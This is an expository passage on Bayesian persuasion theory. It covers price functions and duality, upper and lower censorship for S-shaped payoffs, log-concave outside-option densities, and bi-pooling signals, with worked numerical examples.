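The car dealer's test drive reveals only whether the car's value is above 1/2. The customer buys if her posterior mean is at least 3/4, so u jumps from 0 to 1 there. Let p(m) be 0 up to 1/2 and 4m − 2 above it. This function is convex, lies on or above u, and equals u at the two posterior means the test drive induces, 1/4 and 3/4. It is also linear on each of the two intervals of states the test drive pools, below 1/2 and above 1/2. The average of p under the prior is 1/2, which is also the dealer's probability of a sale, so the test drive is optimal.

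The bound of 2/3 from concavifying over means is also the average of a convex function on or above u, namely the line 4m/3. This bound is higher than necessary because it allows the dealer to pool any states he likes.

The price of the best car, p(1), is 2, although the dealer never earns more than 1 from a sale. The price is higher because a state's price includes what that state contributes to sales in other states. If the dealer pools the best car with one worth 1/2, the two average 3/4 and he sells both.

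### Building the prices from a guess

The theorem checks a candidate but does not supply one. If u has a continuous slope, Dworczak and Kolotilin show that it is enough to guess S, the set of posterior means that the best signal induces. The price function must touch u from above at each of these means, so it has the same slope as u there. That suggests drawing the tangent to u at every x in S and letting p_S(ω) be the height of the highest tangent at ω. A signal with these posterior means is optimal if and only if p_S lies on or above u everywhere and

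p_S(ω) = u(x) + u′(x)(ω − x)

whenever state ω contributes to posterior mean x. In other words, the highest tangent at each state must be the one drawn at the mean to which the signal assigns that state.

The test also shows what is wrong with a signal that is not optimal. In the running example, the best signal so far reveals every state below 1/3 and pools the rest at a posterior mean of 2/3, for a payoff of about 0.525. The tangent to G at 2/3 is the line 4m/3 − 4/27, which crosses G at m = 1/6 and lies above it from there up to 2/3. The tangent is therefore higher than G(ω) at revealed states between 1/6 and 1/3, so the signal fails the test. The sender would do better by adding these states to the pool. Adding a few of them wins over a share G(2/3) of the receivers in those states but slightly lowers the pooled mean, and the tangent measures the net effect of these two changes.

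Even this failed guess gives an upper bound on the best payoff. The function p_S follows G up to 1/6 and the tangent after that, so it is convex and never below G. Its average under the uniform prior is about 0.529, so the best payoff in the running example is between 0.525 and 0.529. Concavifying over means showed only that this payoff is below 0.5625.

### Reading the signal off the prices

If p satisfies the theorem for some H, it also applies to every other optimal signal. Each of these signals also earns ∫ p dF, so both inequalities in the proof must be equalities for it too. We can therefore use p to find properties that all optimal signals share.

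The sender can pool states only where p is linear, so he must reveal the state wherever p is strictly convex. On an interval where p is linear, he can pool states with one another but not with states outside the interval, and every posterior mean he induces must be a point where p equals u. If p equals u at only one point in the interval, he must pool the whole interval, and that point is its mean.

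An example with two groups of receivers shows how this works when u is not S-shaped. Let F be uniform on [0,1]. One third of receivers have outside options spread evenly between 1/4 and 1/2, and the other two thirds have theirs spread evenly between 3/4 and 1. Then u is 0 up to m = 1/4, rises linearly to 1/3 at m = 1/2, stays at 1/3 until m = 3/4, and rises linearly to 1 at m = 1. It bends upwards at 1/4, downwards at 1/2 and upwards again at 3/4.

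A posterior mean of 1/2 is a natural target because it is just enough to win the whole first group, and a slightly higher mean would win nobody else. So let us guess that the sender pools the states from a to 1 − a, whose mean is 1/2, and reveals the others. Then p must be a straight line through (1/2, 1/3) on the pooled interval and must equal u at the revealed states. A convex function cannot jump in the interior of [0,1], so the line must meet u at both a and 1 − a. If a is at most 1/4, then u(a) = 0. Since 1/2 is halfway between a and 1 − a, the height of the line at 1 − a must be twice 1/3, or 2/3. The payoff u reaches 2/3 at 7/8, so 1 − a = 7/8 and a = 1/8.

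The resulting p is 0 up to 1/8, has slope 8/9 from there to 7/8, and equals u above 7/8, where the slope is 8/3. The slopes increase, so p is convex. From 1/8 to 7/8, p touches u only at 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, and lies above u elsewhere on that interval. All the conditions hold, so the guess was right.

The sender gets 3/4 × 1/3 from the pooled states and 1/8 × 5/6 from the top eighth, or about 0.354 in total. He would get about 0.292 from full disclosure and 0.333 from no disclosure. Pooling only above a cutoff, or only below one, never gives him more than 0.333.

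The function u is a straight line in the top eighth and zero in the bottom eighth, so the sender loses nothing by pooling each of these groups as well. A scale with three grades (poor, middling and excellent) is therefore also optimal.

The price of a state ω in the middle pool is 1/3 + (8/9)(ω − 1/2). For example, the sender would persuade a third of receivers by revealing state 3/4, but the price of that state is 5/9 because it offsets weaker states in the pool.

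### When the best signal divides the states into intervals

In this example, a best signal cuts the states into intervals and, within each one, either reveals every state or pools them all. Dworczak and Martini show that a condition on u called affine closure guarantees a best signal of this kind. Dworczak and Kolotilin extend the condition to states with several dimensions. When the state has one dimension, the prior has a density and u has a continuous slope, their version requires that no two different points x and y have the same tangent line with u staying on or below that line between them. The best signal is then unique and divides the states into revealed and pooled intervals.

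If a straight stretch of p touched u at two points, u would be tangent to the same line at both and would lie on or below it in between. If u has no such pair of points, p touches u only once on each pooled stretch, which therefore has a single posterior mean. Payoffs that are strictly convex up to some point and strictly concave after it meet this condition. The payoff with two groups of receivers does not, because any two points on one of its straight pieces share a tangent, which is why its best signal is not unique.

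A payoff with two equal peaks can fail more seriously. Let u(m) = −(m − 1/3)²(m − 2/3)², which is zero at 1/3 and 2/3 and negative everywhere else, and let the prior be uniform. The constant function p = 0 is convex and lies on or above u, so any signal that induces only the means 1/3 and 2/3 is optimal. One such signal, as before, separates the states between 1/12 and 7/12 from the rest. But no division into revealed and pooled intervals is optimal, because a pooled interval that starts at 0 and has mean 1/3 ends at 2/3, and the remaining states average 5/6. Dworczak and Kolotilin also state a slightly weaker condition that cannot be relaxed further, in the sense that whenever it fails, some priors have optimal signals that do not divide the states in this way.

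### Does a price function always exist?

So far we have found p by guessing, but a suitable p may not exist. To see when an optimal signal is certain to have one, we compare two problems. In the first, the sender chooses a contraction H of F to maximise ∫ u dH. In the second, we choose a convex function p on or above u to minimise ∫ p dF. The second problem is the *dual* of the first. The two-inequality proof shows that the sender's payoff never exceeds the value of the dual, a result called *weak duality*. *Strong duality* holds if both problems have solutions and their values are equal. Every optimal signal then has a price function that proves it optimal.

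In the mean-based case, strong duality holds if u is Lipschitz. The slope of G in the running example is never more than 3/2, so a price function exists there. The Lipschitz condition is not necessary, since the car dealer's payoff jumps and his problem still has a price function.

Dworczak and Martini proved strong duality using several approximation arguments and techniques for optimisation under stochastic dominance constraints, which restrict how spread out a distribution may be. *A simple proof of strong duality in the linear persuasion problem* (Dizdar and Kovac, 2020) gives a much shorter proof under slightly weaker assumptions. It shows directly that an optimal price function exists, then exchanges the roles of the two problems to show that their values are equal.

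Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach*, had reached a closely related dual from another direction. He studied a receiver with private information who decides whether to act, and derived conditions under which full disclosure, no disclosure and the revelation of intervals are optimal. To see how his approach works in the mean-based case, let the sender choose the joint distribution of the state ω and the posterior mean x, instead of H alone. His payoff is linear in that distribution, and so are the two constraints on it. The states must occur with their prior probabilities, and the states that lead to x must average x. The problem is then a linear programme, and linear programming attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which measures how much the sender would gain if the constraint were loosened a little. The multiplier on the first constraint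 is a price p(ω), and the multiplier on the second is a number q(x). Together they must satisfy

p(ω) ≥ u(x) + q(x)(ω − x) for all x and ω.

In the case with two groups of receivers, q(1/2) is 8/9, the slope of the line over the pooled states. This is how much the sender would gain per unit increase in the pooled mean if he could raise it without giving up anything elsewhere.

The inequality means that, for each x, p lies on or above a line with slope q(x) through the point of the graph of u at x. Taking the highest of these lines at each ω gives a convex function on or above u. Conversely, if p is convex and lies on or above u, then at each x some line touches p and never rises above it, and its slope can serve as q(x). The price functions of Dworczak and Martini and those of Kolotilin therefore solve the same problem. They differ only in whether signals are described by the integral test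 for H or by joint distributions. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive both versions from a more general duality.

### Prices for states

The general version drops the assumption that only the posterior mean matters. The sender's payoff is again U(μ), where μ is the receiver's whole belief, and the prices now attach to states. A belief μ costs Σ_ω p(ω)μ(ω), the average price of the states under that belief. The prices must make every belief cost at least as much as it earns,

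U(μ) ≤ Σ_ω p(ω)μ(ω) for every belief μ,

and among all such prices we look for those that make the prior cheapest.

Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret this as a production problem. The states are raw materials and the prior is a producer's stock of them. Inducing belief μ is a process that uses the materials in the proportions μ and yields the income U(μ). A wholesaler wants to buy the entire stock as cheaply as possible, but must offer prices high enough that the producer never prefers to process any of it.

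In the courtroom example, the materials are innocent and guilty defendants, and the right prices are 0 and 2. The price of a guilty defendant is 2 because he makes it possible to convict an innocent one too. A belief of 0.5 combines the two types in equal parts, so its price is 1, which equals its payoff. Certainty of innocence has a price and a payoff of 0. Certainty of guilt has a price of 2 but a payoff of only 1, so the prosecutor never reveals guilt. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, the average price per defendant is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which equals the conviction rate under the prosecutor's best investigation.

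The cost of a belief is linear in the belief, so its graph is a line when there are two states and a *hyperplane*, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line, when there are more. For the prosecutor, it is the line 2μ that bounded the concave closure from above. At the best prices, the graph touches the concave closure at the prior and is nowhere below the closure, so it is called a *supporting hyperplane*. The price of state ω is the graph's height at the belief that assigns probability 1 to ω.

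The prices therefore also limit how much the sender can gain from a change in the prior. If the probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the value of the stock rises by 0.02, so the prosecutor's best conviction rate can rise by at most 0.02. In this case it rises by exactly that much.

### Why prices can fail to exist with infinitely many states

If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each one positive probability, a supporting hyperplane exists whatever the shape of U. Such a prior lies in the interior of the set of beliefs, and a concave function has a supporting hyperplane at every interior point. A concave function may lack one at the boundary. For example, √x is concave on [0,1], but its slope at x = 0 is infinite, so the only candidate for a supporting line there is vertical, which corresponds to no finite prices.

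With infinitely many states, every prior is on the boundary. Some sets of states have arbitrarily small probability, so even a small step in the wrong direction would make a probability negative.

Sometimes no continuous price function can prove that an optimal signal is optimal. Let the prior be uniform on [0,1], and suppose that the sender gets 1 if the receiver believes that the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 0 at every other belief. The states 0 and 1 have probability zero, so no signal induces this belief with positive probability. Every signal therefore gives the sender an expected payoff of 0, and all signals are optimal. Prices that prove this would have to average 0 under the prior. They can't be negative, because the sender gets 0 when the receiver is certain of the state, and p(0) and p(1) must average at least 1. A price function with a tall spike at each end meets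 these requirements, and narrower spikes bring its average closer to 0. But a continuous function that is never negative and is positive at 0 or 1 has a positive average, so no best price function exists.

The two problems still have the same value here, since the dual comes as close to 0 as we like. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that whenever U is bounded and never jumps down in the limit (it is *upper semicontinuous*), the values agree and the sender's problem has a solution. The dual may not have one, which is why their condition for full disclosure, that no belief earns more than revealing its states would, is not necessary for every U. In the example, full disclosure is optimal but the condition fails at the one belief that earns 1.

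They also show that the best prices exist exactly when the sender's best payoff has *bounded steepness* at the prior, meaning that if the prior changes, the payoff rises by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the old and new priors. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. In the example, suppose we shift all the states within ε of either end to that end. The prior moves by ε², but the sender can now induce his favourite belief with probability 2ε. His gain per unit of distance is 2/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

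Bounded steepness is hard to check directly because it concerns the concave closure, which is what we are trying to find. It is enough that U itself is Lipschitz, which is easier to check. Take two nearby priors and a best signal for one of them. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that one can adjust the signal's posteriors so that they average to the other prior, and that the average adjustment need be no larger than the distance between the priors. Because U is Lipschitz, the sender's payoff then falls by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. The same holds with the priors swapped, so the steepness is bounded.

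### From prices of states to prices of means

If the payoff depends only on the posterior mean, the prices of states P(ω) determine prices of means. In an earlier draft, Dworczak and Kolotilin define p(m) as the cost of the cheapest pool of states whose mean is m:

p(m) = min { ∫ P(ω) dμ(ω) : the mean of μ is m }.

This p has all the properties that the verification theorem requires. It is at least u(m) at each mean m, because every belief with mean m earns u(m) and has a price of at least u(m). It is convex, because mixing the lowest-priced pools for x and y gives a pool whose mean and price are the corresponding weighted averages, and p at that mean is at most the price of this mixture. p(ω) never exceeds P(ω), because the state ω on its own is one of the pools with mean ω. Replacing P by p therefore never raises the price of the prior.

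The general duality therefore implies the convexity that the firm enforced in the persuasion economy. In the production story, a producer facing non-convex prices would pool his materials before selling them, so the wholesaler may as well offer convex prices from the start. With three or more dimensions, the cost of the cheapest pool can be discontinuous even when the prices of states are continuous, and Dworczak and Kolotilin then build the prices of means from hyperplanes instead.

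Prices for states remain useful even when the receiver's best action is not her posterior mean. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues show that strong duality holds for their larger class of problems, whether we describe the sender's choice by the beliefs he induces or by the joint distribution of actions and states. The same price functions are optimal under both descriptions.

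## When is it best to hide only the states above a cutoff?

*Upper censorship* is a signal that reveals every state below a cutoff and pools all states above it. In the running example, the best signal so far is upper censorship with a cutoff of 1/3, but the sender would do better with a larger pool. The optimal signal is also upper censorship, with a cutoff below 1/3.

The payoff u is *S-shaped* if it is convex up to some point x, its inflection point, and concave after it, or equivalently if its slope first rises and then falls. In their paper on censorship, Kolotilin and colleagues assume that the prior has a positive density f on the whole of [0,1] and that u has a continuous second derivative. They prove that if u is S-shaped, upper censorship is optimal for every prior density. If u is not S-shaped, there is some prior density for which no upper censorship is optimal.

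The theorem includes full disclosure and no disclosure as special cases, since they are upper censorship with cutoffs of 1 and 0. It also applies to convex and concave functions, which count as S-shaped with one of the two parts missing.

### The two effects of moving the cutoff

Let c be the cutoff and let y = E[ω | ω ≥ c] be the mean of the pool. The sender's expected payoff is

W(c) = ∫₀ᶜ u(ω) f(ω) dω + (1 − F(c)) u(y).

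Suppose he raises c slightly, so that he now reveals the lowest states in the pool. In those states his payoff drops from u(y) to u(c). But the pool's mean rises once these states have left it, which raises his payoff in all the states that remain. The mean rises at the rate

dy/dc = f(c)(y − c) / (1 − F(c)),

so the increase is larger if the departing states lie far below the mean or if the pool is small. The benefit is u′(y) times this rate, over a pool of probability 1 − F(c). The size of the pool cancels, which leaves

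W′(c) = f(c) [u(c) + u′(y)(y − c) − u(y)].

If the best cutoff lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects balance there:

u(c) + u′(y)(y − c) = u(y).

This is the *tangency condition*, which means that the tangent to u at the pool mean y meets the graph of u again at the cutoff c. If W′ is negative from the start, the best cutoff is 0 and the sender reveals nothing.

In the running example y = (1 + c)/2, because the prior is uniform. At a cutoff of 0, revealing the lowest states costs the sender G(1/2) − G(0) = 0.5 per unit of probability, while the rise in the pool's mean brings him 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, so he should raise the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1/3 the cost is 13/27 and the benefit is 12/27, so he has gone too far. Substituting G into the formula for W′ gives

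W′(c) = (1 − c)² (1/4 − c),

which is positive below 1/4 and negative above it. The best cutoff is therefore c = 1/4 and the pool mean is y = 5/8.

We can check the tangency condition directly. G(1/4) is 40/256, the slope g(5/8) is 45/32, and y − c is 3/8. The left side is 40/256 + 45/32 × 3/8 = 40/256 + 135/256 = 175/256, and G(5/8) is also 175/256. The sender's payoff is

∫₀^(1/4) (3m² − 2m³) dm + 3/4 × 175/256 = 539/1024 ≈ 0.526,

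compared with 0.5 under full disclosure or no disclosure.

### Why the inflection point lies between the cutoff and the pool mean

In the running example the inflection point is 1/2, which lies between the cutoff of 1/4 and the pool mean of 5/8. To see why this happens in general, rewrite the tangency condition as

u′(y) = [u(y) − u(c)] / (y − c).

The slope of u at y must equal its average slope between c and y. If u were strictly convex from c to y, its slope would be highest at y and therefore above the average, so the sender would gain by raising the cutoff. If u were strictly concave there, its slope at y would be below the average, and he would gain by lowering the cutoff. So u must change from convex to concave somewhere between c and y.

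The pool therefore always includes states in the convex part of u. In the running example, the sender would rather reveal the states between 1/4 and 1/2 than pool them only with one another. He pools them because they can share a message with much better states.

An S-shaped payoff also makes the best cutoff easy to find, because W has a single peak. If raising the cutoff no longer increases W, then by the slope argument y is in the concave part of u. Raising the cutoff further moves y along this part to where u is flatter, and the tangent at the new y is higher than the old tangent at every state below the old y. The tangent therefore stays above u at the cutoff, so a further increase doesn't raise W either. Kolotilin and colleagues show that W is single-peaked for every prior density if and only if u is S-shaped.

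### Why no other signal does better

So far we have compared upper censorship only with other upper censorship. To compare it with all signals, we need a price function. Let p follow u up to the cutoff and the tangent at y after it:

p(m) = u(m) for m < c, and p(m) = u(y) + u′(y)(m − y) for m ≥ c.

Take a cutoff c between 0 and 1 that satisfies the tangency condition, so p has no jump at c. We first check that p is never below u. The function u is concave from x upwards, so it lies on or below its tangent at y there. Between c and x, u is convex, so the tangent minus u is concave. This difference is zero at c and at least zero at x, so it can't be negative in between.

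Next, p is convex. It equals u up to c, where u is convex, and is a straight line after that. The slope of p cannot fall at c, because the line meets u at c and stays on or above it afterward.

Finally, the average of p under the prior is W(c). Below c, p equals u. Above c, p is a straight line, so its average over the pooled states is its height at their mean, which is u(y). The verification theorem then implies that no signal gives the sender more than W(c). If c = 0, p is everywhere the tangent line at the prior mean, and the same argument works, except that the gap at 0 may be positive.

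Kolotilin and colleagues describe p as the payoff of an imaginary third party. Because p is convex, she likes risk and would choose full disclosure, which gives her W(c). If u is strictly S-shaped, upper censorship with this cutoff is the sender's only optimal signal.

### Why he reveals the bad news

Hiding only the states above a cutoff makes a sender precise about the worst states and vague about the best, even though he wants the receiver to think well of his proposal. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Political Disagreement and Information in Elections*, found the same pattern in a model of an incumbent party that designs a policy experiment, such as a pilot scheme, before an election. High states help the party's candidate, yet under the paper's assumptions the party reveals the low states and hides the high ones.

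Suppose the sender adds a small probability of state ω to a pool with mean y. Per unit of probability, the sender gains u(y) − u(ω) from hiding the state but loses u′(y)(y − ω) because the pool's mean falls. Both the gain and the loss are larger for lower states. In the running example, with y = 5/8, hiding state 0.4 gains 0.332 and loses 0.316, so it belongs in the pool. Hiding state 0 gains 0.684 but loses 0.879, so the sender does better to reveal it.

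As ω falls, the damage from hiding it grows at the constant rate u′(y), while the gain grows at the rate u′(ω). Below the cutoff, u is convex and flatter than at y, so the damage grows faster. Therefore, if a state just below the cutoff isn't worth hiding, no lower state is. In terms of outside options, revealing a bad state or a terrible one persuades almost nobody, so the sender gives up little more by revealing the terrible one, whereas hiding it would harm the pool much more.

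### When the payoff is not S-shaped

The second half of the theorem is that S-shaped payoffs are the only ones for which upper censorship is optimal for every prior. If u is not S-shaped, it must be strictly concave on some interval and strictly convex on a higher one. If the prior puts a small probability on the lower interval and the rest on the higher one, the sender would like to pool the states in the lower interval and reveal those in the higher one. Lower censorship does this by pooling the states below a cutoff and revealing those above it.

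Upper censorship can't do both. If its cutoff is in or above the higher interval, it reveals all the states in the lower one. If its cutoff is below the higher interval, it pools that entire interval, which causes a large loss because almost all the probability is there and u is strictly convex. The low states are too rare for any benefit from pooling them to make up for this loss. We can then spread a little probability over the rest of [0,1], so that the prior has a positive density everywhere, without changing the ranking. Kolotilin and colleagues use a prior of this type and credit the proof to Ju Hu.

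Upper censorship can be optimal for some priors even when u is not S-shaped. Kolotilin (2018) gives the exact test for a given prior. For upper censorship with a cutoff c between 0 and 1, the test requires u to be convex below c, to lie on or below its tangent at y at all points above c, and to touch that tangent at c. The proof above used these properties, and an S-shaped u is just one way to guarantee them.

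In the running example, the tangent reaches about 1.21 at m = 1, while G(1) is 1. Suppose we change the payoff near 1 so that it bends upwards again and ends at 1.1, still below the tangent. The new payoff isn't S-shaped, but a sender with a uniform prior should still use a cutoff of 1/4. If the prior were concentrated around the new bend, upper censorship could fail.

We can use Kolotilin's test to determine whether hiding only the states above a cutoff is optimal in a particular problem, but we need to know the prior F. We can check the S-shape from the payoff alone. If the payoff has this shape, hiding only the states above a cutoff is optimal whatever the prior, although the best cutoff still depends on F.

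Alonso and Câmara had already shown that upper censorship is optimal when the number of states is finite and the payoff is strictly increasing with a single-peaked slope. Their condition does not depend on the prior either, but they proved only that it is sufficient. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* proved the converse and extended the result to a continuum of states. The S-shaped payoff has since become a standard starting point, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) treats it as the canonical case when studying limits on how informative a signal may be.

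### Splitting the cutoff state

If there are finitely many states, the best cutoff may fall on a state that has positive probability, and the sender may then have to pool that state only some of the time. In the prosecutor's best investigation, for example, innocence is the cutoff state, and he reveals it with probability 4/7 and pools it with guilt otherwise.

Randomising like this may be hard to enforce, since nobody can tell from a single case whether the sender used the right odds. In a 2019 draft of the censorship paper, Kolotilin and colleagues therefore also consider a sender who may only divide the states into groups of neighbours. With an S-shaped payoff, upper censorship is still his best choice, but he must either always pool the cutoff state or always reveal it.

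This restriction can greatly reduce the sender's payoff. In one example, the state is 0, 1/4 or 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the receiver accepts if her posterior mean is at least 1/2. The sender's best signal pools state 1 with half of the cases in which the state is 1/4, and she accepts with probability 1/2. If he may not randomise and may pool only neighbouring states, he can do no better than full disclosure, and she accepts with probability 1/6. If he may pool any states but still may not randomise, he does best by pooling 0 with 1 and revealing 1/4, which raises the probability to 1/3. That signal is not upper censorship, even though smooth S-shaped functions can approximate the sender's payoff.

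### A single peak in the outside options

When the sender cares only about acceptance, u = G and the slope of u is the density g. So u is S-shaped exactly when g has a single peak, and the inflection point is the most common outside option. Upper censorship is therefore optimal for every prior if most receivers have similar outside options and fewer receivers have options farther from the most common one. An increasing or decreasing density also counts as single-peaked, with its peak at one end of the interval.

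In the extreme case, the sender knows the receiver's outside option, r. If the prior is uniform and r is between 1/2 and 1, Kolotilin and colleagues show in their draft that the best cutoff is 2r − 1, which gives the pooled states a mean of r. The receiver then accepts with probability 2(1 − r), twice the probability under full disclosure. The car dealer's test drive is the case r = 3/4. In the running example, where outside options vary widely, censorship raises the probability of acceptance only from 0.5 to 0.526.

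Now suppose the outside option is slightly uncertain, with a symmetric density concentrated around a peak x above the prior mean. A pool mean just below x would persuade fewer than half of the receivers, so the sender sets it slightly above x. Raising it much further would persuade few additional receivers and shrink the pool. This also explains why the pool mean lies above the inflection point.

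The sender needs a similar safety margin if the outside option is known but the receiver makes mistakes. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, consider receivers who follow the *logit* rule. Such a receiver is more likely to accept the better the proposal looks, and accepts half the time when she is indifferent. A cutoff that leaves a rational receiver just willing to accept would therefore persuade a logit receiver only half the time. Her probability of acceptance is convex in m below r and concave above it, so upper censorship is still optimal. They find that the sender should pool no more, and often less, than he would with a rational receiver.

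### A sender who also cares about the receiver

Some senders care about more than acceptance. A government may want support for a policy but also want citizens to be right to give it, and a recommender system may serve both producers and consumers. Suppose the sender gets 1 + ρ(ω − r) from acceptance and 0 from rejection, where ρ is the weight he gives to the receiver's welfare. His payoff is then

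u(m) = G(m) + ρ ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr.

The integral is the receiver's expected payoff, which is always convex in m, so a positive ρ makes the sender more inclined to reveal. But the sum of a convex function and an S-shaped one isn't always S-shaped, so a single peak in g is no longer enough to guarantee that hiding only the states above a cutoff is optimal.

For example, let g(r) = 2/(1 + r)², which is highest at 0 and falls as r rises. If ρ = 0, then u = G is concave and the sender reveals nothing. If ρ = 1.5, u is concave up to 1/3 and convex after that. With a uniform prior, the sender then does best to pool the states below about 0.51 and reveal those above, which is lower censorship.

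The condition that rules this out is *log-concavity*. A positive density g is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, which means that g′/g, the proportional rate at which g changes, never increases. Many familiar densities have this property, including the normal, the logistic and the uniform. To see why it is enough, differentiate u twice:

u″(m) = g′(m) + ρ g(m) = g(m) [g′(m)/g(m) + ρ].

Since g is positive, u″ has the same sign as the bracket. If g is log-concave, the bracket never increases, so it can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. For every ρ, u is therefore convex and then concave, and by the theorem upper censorship is optimal for every prior density.

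Conversely, suppose that g is not log-concave. Then g′/g increases on some interval. If we set ρ to the value of −g′/g at a point inside this interval, the bracket changes from negative to positive there. The payoff is then concave before that point and convex after it, so it is not S-shaped. Upper censorship is therefore not optimal for some prior. Kolotilin and colleagues conclude that upper censorship is optimal for all priors and all weights exactly when g is log-concave.

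"All weights" includes negative values of ρ, which describe a sender who prefers the receiver to do badly. If we consider only weights of zero or more, a weaker condition is enough, namely that g has a single peak and is log-concave from the peak onwards. Before the peak, g′ is positive or zero, so the bracket cannot be negative there.

The density in the running example is log-concave because g′(m)/g(m) = 1/m − 1/(1 − m) is decreasing. The inflection point is 1/2 if ρ = 0 and about 0.618 if ρ = 1. However large ρ is, u remains concave close to 1, so the sender always pools some of the highest states. Few receivers have outside options near 1, so receivers gain very little from being able to tell excellent proposals from slightly better ones.

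### The exponential case

If g is exponential, g′/g is a constant, −λ, so the bracket is ρ − λ for every m and u has no inflection point. If ρ is greater than λ, u is strictly convex and full disclosure is the only optimal signal. If ρ is less than λ, u is strictly concave and the sender reveals nothing. If they are equal, u is linear and the sender is indifferent between all signals. The uniform density is the case λ = 0, in which any positive concern for the receiver leads to full disclosure.

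Kolotilin and colleagues also prove that, in the outside-option model with unrestricted signals, the exponential density is the only one for which the sender does best by revealing either everything or nothing, whatever the prior and the weight ρ. For any other density, partial disclosure is best for some prior and ρ. In some earlier models of how much sellers should tell buyers, including those of Lewis and Sappington in 1994 and Johnson and Myatt in 2006, it is also best to reveal everything or nothing.

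Considering the wrong family of signals can also make full disclosure or no disclosure look optimal. In the running example, suppose the sender can pool only the states below a cutoff. His payoff is 0.5 at a cutoff of 0 (full disclosure), falls to about 0.474 at a cutoff of 3/4, and returns to 0.5 at a cutoff of 1 (no disclosure). The two extremes are the best signals in this family, but upper censorship gives him a higher payoff than either.

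### Lower censorship

Measuring the state downwards from 1 instead of upwards from 0 gives a mirror image of all these results. *Lower censorship* pools the states below a cutoff and reveals those above it. It is optimal for every prior density if and only if u is concave up to some point and convex after it. The tangency condition is unchanged, except that the pool mean y now lies below the cutoff c.

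When the sender cares only about acceptance, g must fall and then rise for it to be best to hide only the states below a cutoff. Most receivers then have either very poor or very good outside options. Let the prior be uniform and g(r) = 3(2r − 1)², which is zero at 1/2 and highest at the two ends. The best cutoff is 3/4 and the pool mean is 3/8, the mirror image of the running example. The sender's payoff is about 0.553, while full disclosure and no disclosure again give 0.5. Receivers with poor outside options accept even a mediocre pool, so the sender reveals only the excellent states, which are needed to persuade the others.

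If the sender also gives weight ρ to the receiver's welfare, lower censorship is optimal for every prior and every ρ when g is *log-convex*, meaning that g′/g never decreases. Alonso and Câmara find the same reversal in their election model, where voters compare the incumbent party's candidate with a challenger whose competence is still unknown when the party designs its experiment. The party uses upper censorship if the density of the challenger's competence is log-concave. It uses lower censorship if that density is log-convex and the way the state affects voters is changed to match.

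### Where censorship appears

School grades are a natural example of upper censorship, because a single top grade can cover students of different ability. Ostrovsky and Schwarz, in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling*, study schools that leave information off transcripts to improve their students' average job placement. Some transcripts show only full letter grades, although the school's records distinguish a B+ from a B−. In their model, many schools compete to place students, so the amount of information disclosed is an equilibrium outcome rather than one sender's best choice.

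Censorship also appears in models of bank stress tests, where a regulator decides how much to publish about each bank's health. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that some signals seem impractical in finance, such as a rating that gives strong and weak institutions the same grade and middling ones a different one. Upper censorship avoids this problem because it pools only neighbouring states.

Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, studies producers who choose how much to invest in quality once they know how a certifier will report it. He finds that simple systems, such as quality assurance and pass-fail rules, are optimal under standard assumptions. Online platforms face a problem closer to this section's when they award a badge to every product above some standard and show detailed ratings for the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that platforms whose users sometimes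 choose badly can keep such badges but should award them to fewer products.

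## What does the best signal look like when censorship is not optimal?

*Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that dividing the states into revealed and pooled intervals does not always give the best signal. Its example is a payoff with two equal peaks, at the posterior means 1/3 and 2/3. With a uniform prior, if the sender announces only whether the state is below or above a cutoff c, the posterior means are c/2 and (1 + c)/2. These always differ by 1/2, so they cannot both be at the peaks, which are 1/3 apart.

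The sender has to mix low and high states to bring the two means closer together. The signal that separates the states between 1/12 and 7/12 from the rest does this by pooling the worst states with the best.

A signal is *bi-pooling* if it divides the states into intervals and, within each interval, either reveals every state or induces at most two posterior means. Censorship is the special case in which no interval has two means. In one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, the sender induces means of 0.2 and 0.4 when the state is between 0.1 and 0.6, pools all states above 0.8, and reveals the rest. They prove that if no single state has positive probability and u is upper semicontinuous, some bi-pooling signal is optimal.

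### Extreme points

Suppose the sender tosses a coin to choose between two signals and tells the receiver which one he is using. The distribution of posterior means is then the average of the two signals' distributions. The sender's expected payoff is likewise the average of his expected payoffs from the two signals, so at least one of them is at least as good for him as the coin toss.

A contraction of F is an *extreme point* of the set of contractions if it is not an average of two other contractions. The extreme points of a polygon are its corners, and a linear function on a polygon always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may also do so along a side. *Bauer's maximum principle* extends this to infinite-dimensional sets. It applies here because the sender's payoff ∫ u dH is linear in H and the set of contractions is convex and compact. Some extreme point is therefore optimal,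 so we only need to find out what the extreme points look like.

With a uniform prior, for example, suppose H gives posterior means of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The sender can produce H by tossing a coin, saying nothing after heads, and announcing after tails whether the state is above or below 1/2. H is therefore a mixture of the distributions from two simpler signals, so it is not an extreme point. Whatever the sender's payoff, either always saying nothing or always announcing whether the state is above or below 1/2 is at least as good as H.

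### Why two posterior means are enough

The same kind of split works for any three posterior means in one pooled interval. Consider an interval from a to b where the integral test holds with equality at both ends and strictly in between. Suppose that H puts positive probability on three means x₁ < x₂ < x₃ inside it. Choose β so that

βx₁ + (1 − β)x₃ = x₂.

We can move a small probability ε away from x₂, giving βε to x₁ and (1 − β)ε to x₃, without changing the total probability or the average. This spreads H out slightly, but the integral test has some slack between x₁ and x₃, so the new distribution still passes if ε is small. The opposite transfer, from x₁ and x₃ to x₂, also gives a contraction. H is the average of these two distributions, so it is not an extreme point. If no single posterior mean has positive probability, we can make the same transfers between three small groups of means.

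If an interval has only two posterior means, no such transfer exists, because the total probability and the average determine how often each mean occurs. Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information*, show that each further linear constraint on H can add one more mean, so with n such constraints the sender needs at most n + 2 means in each interval.

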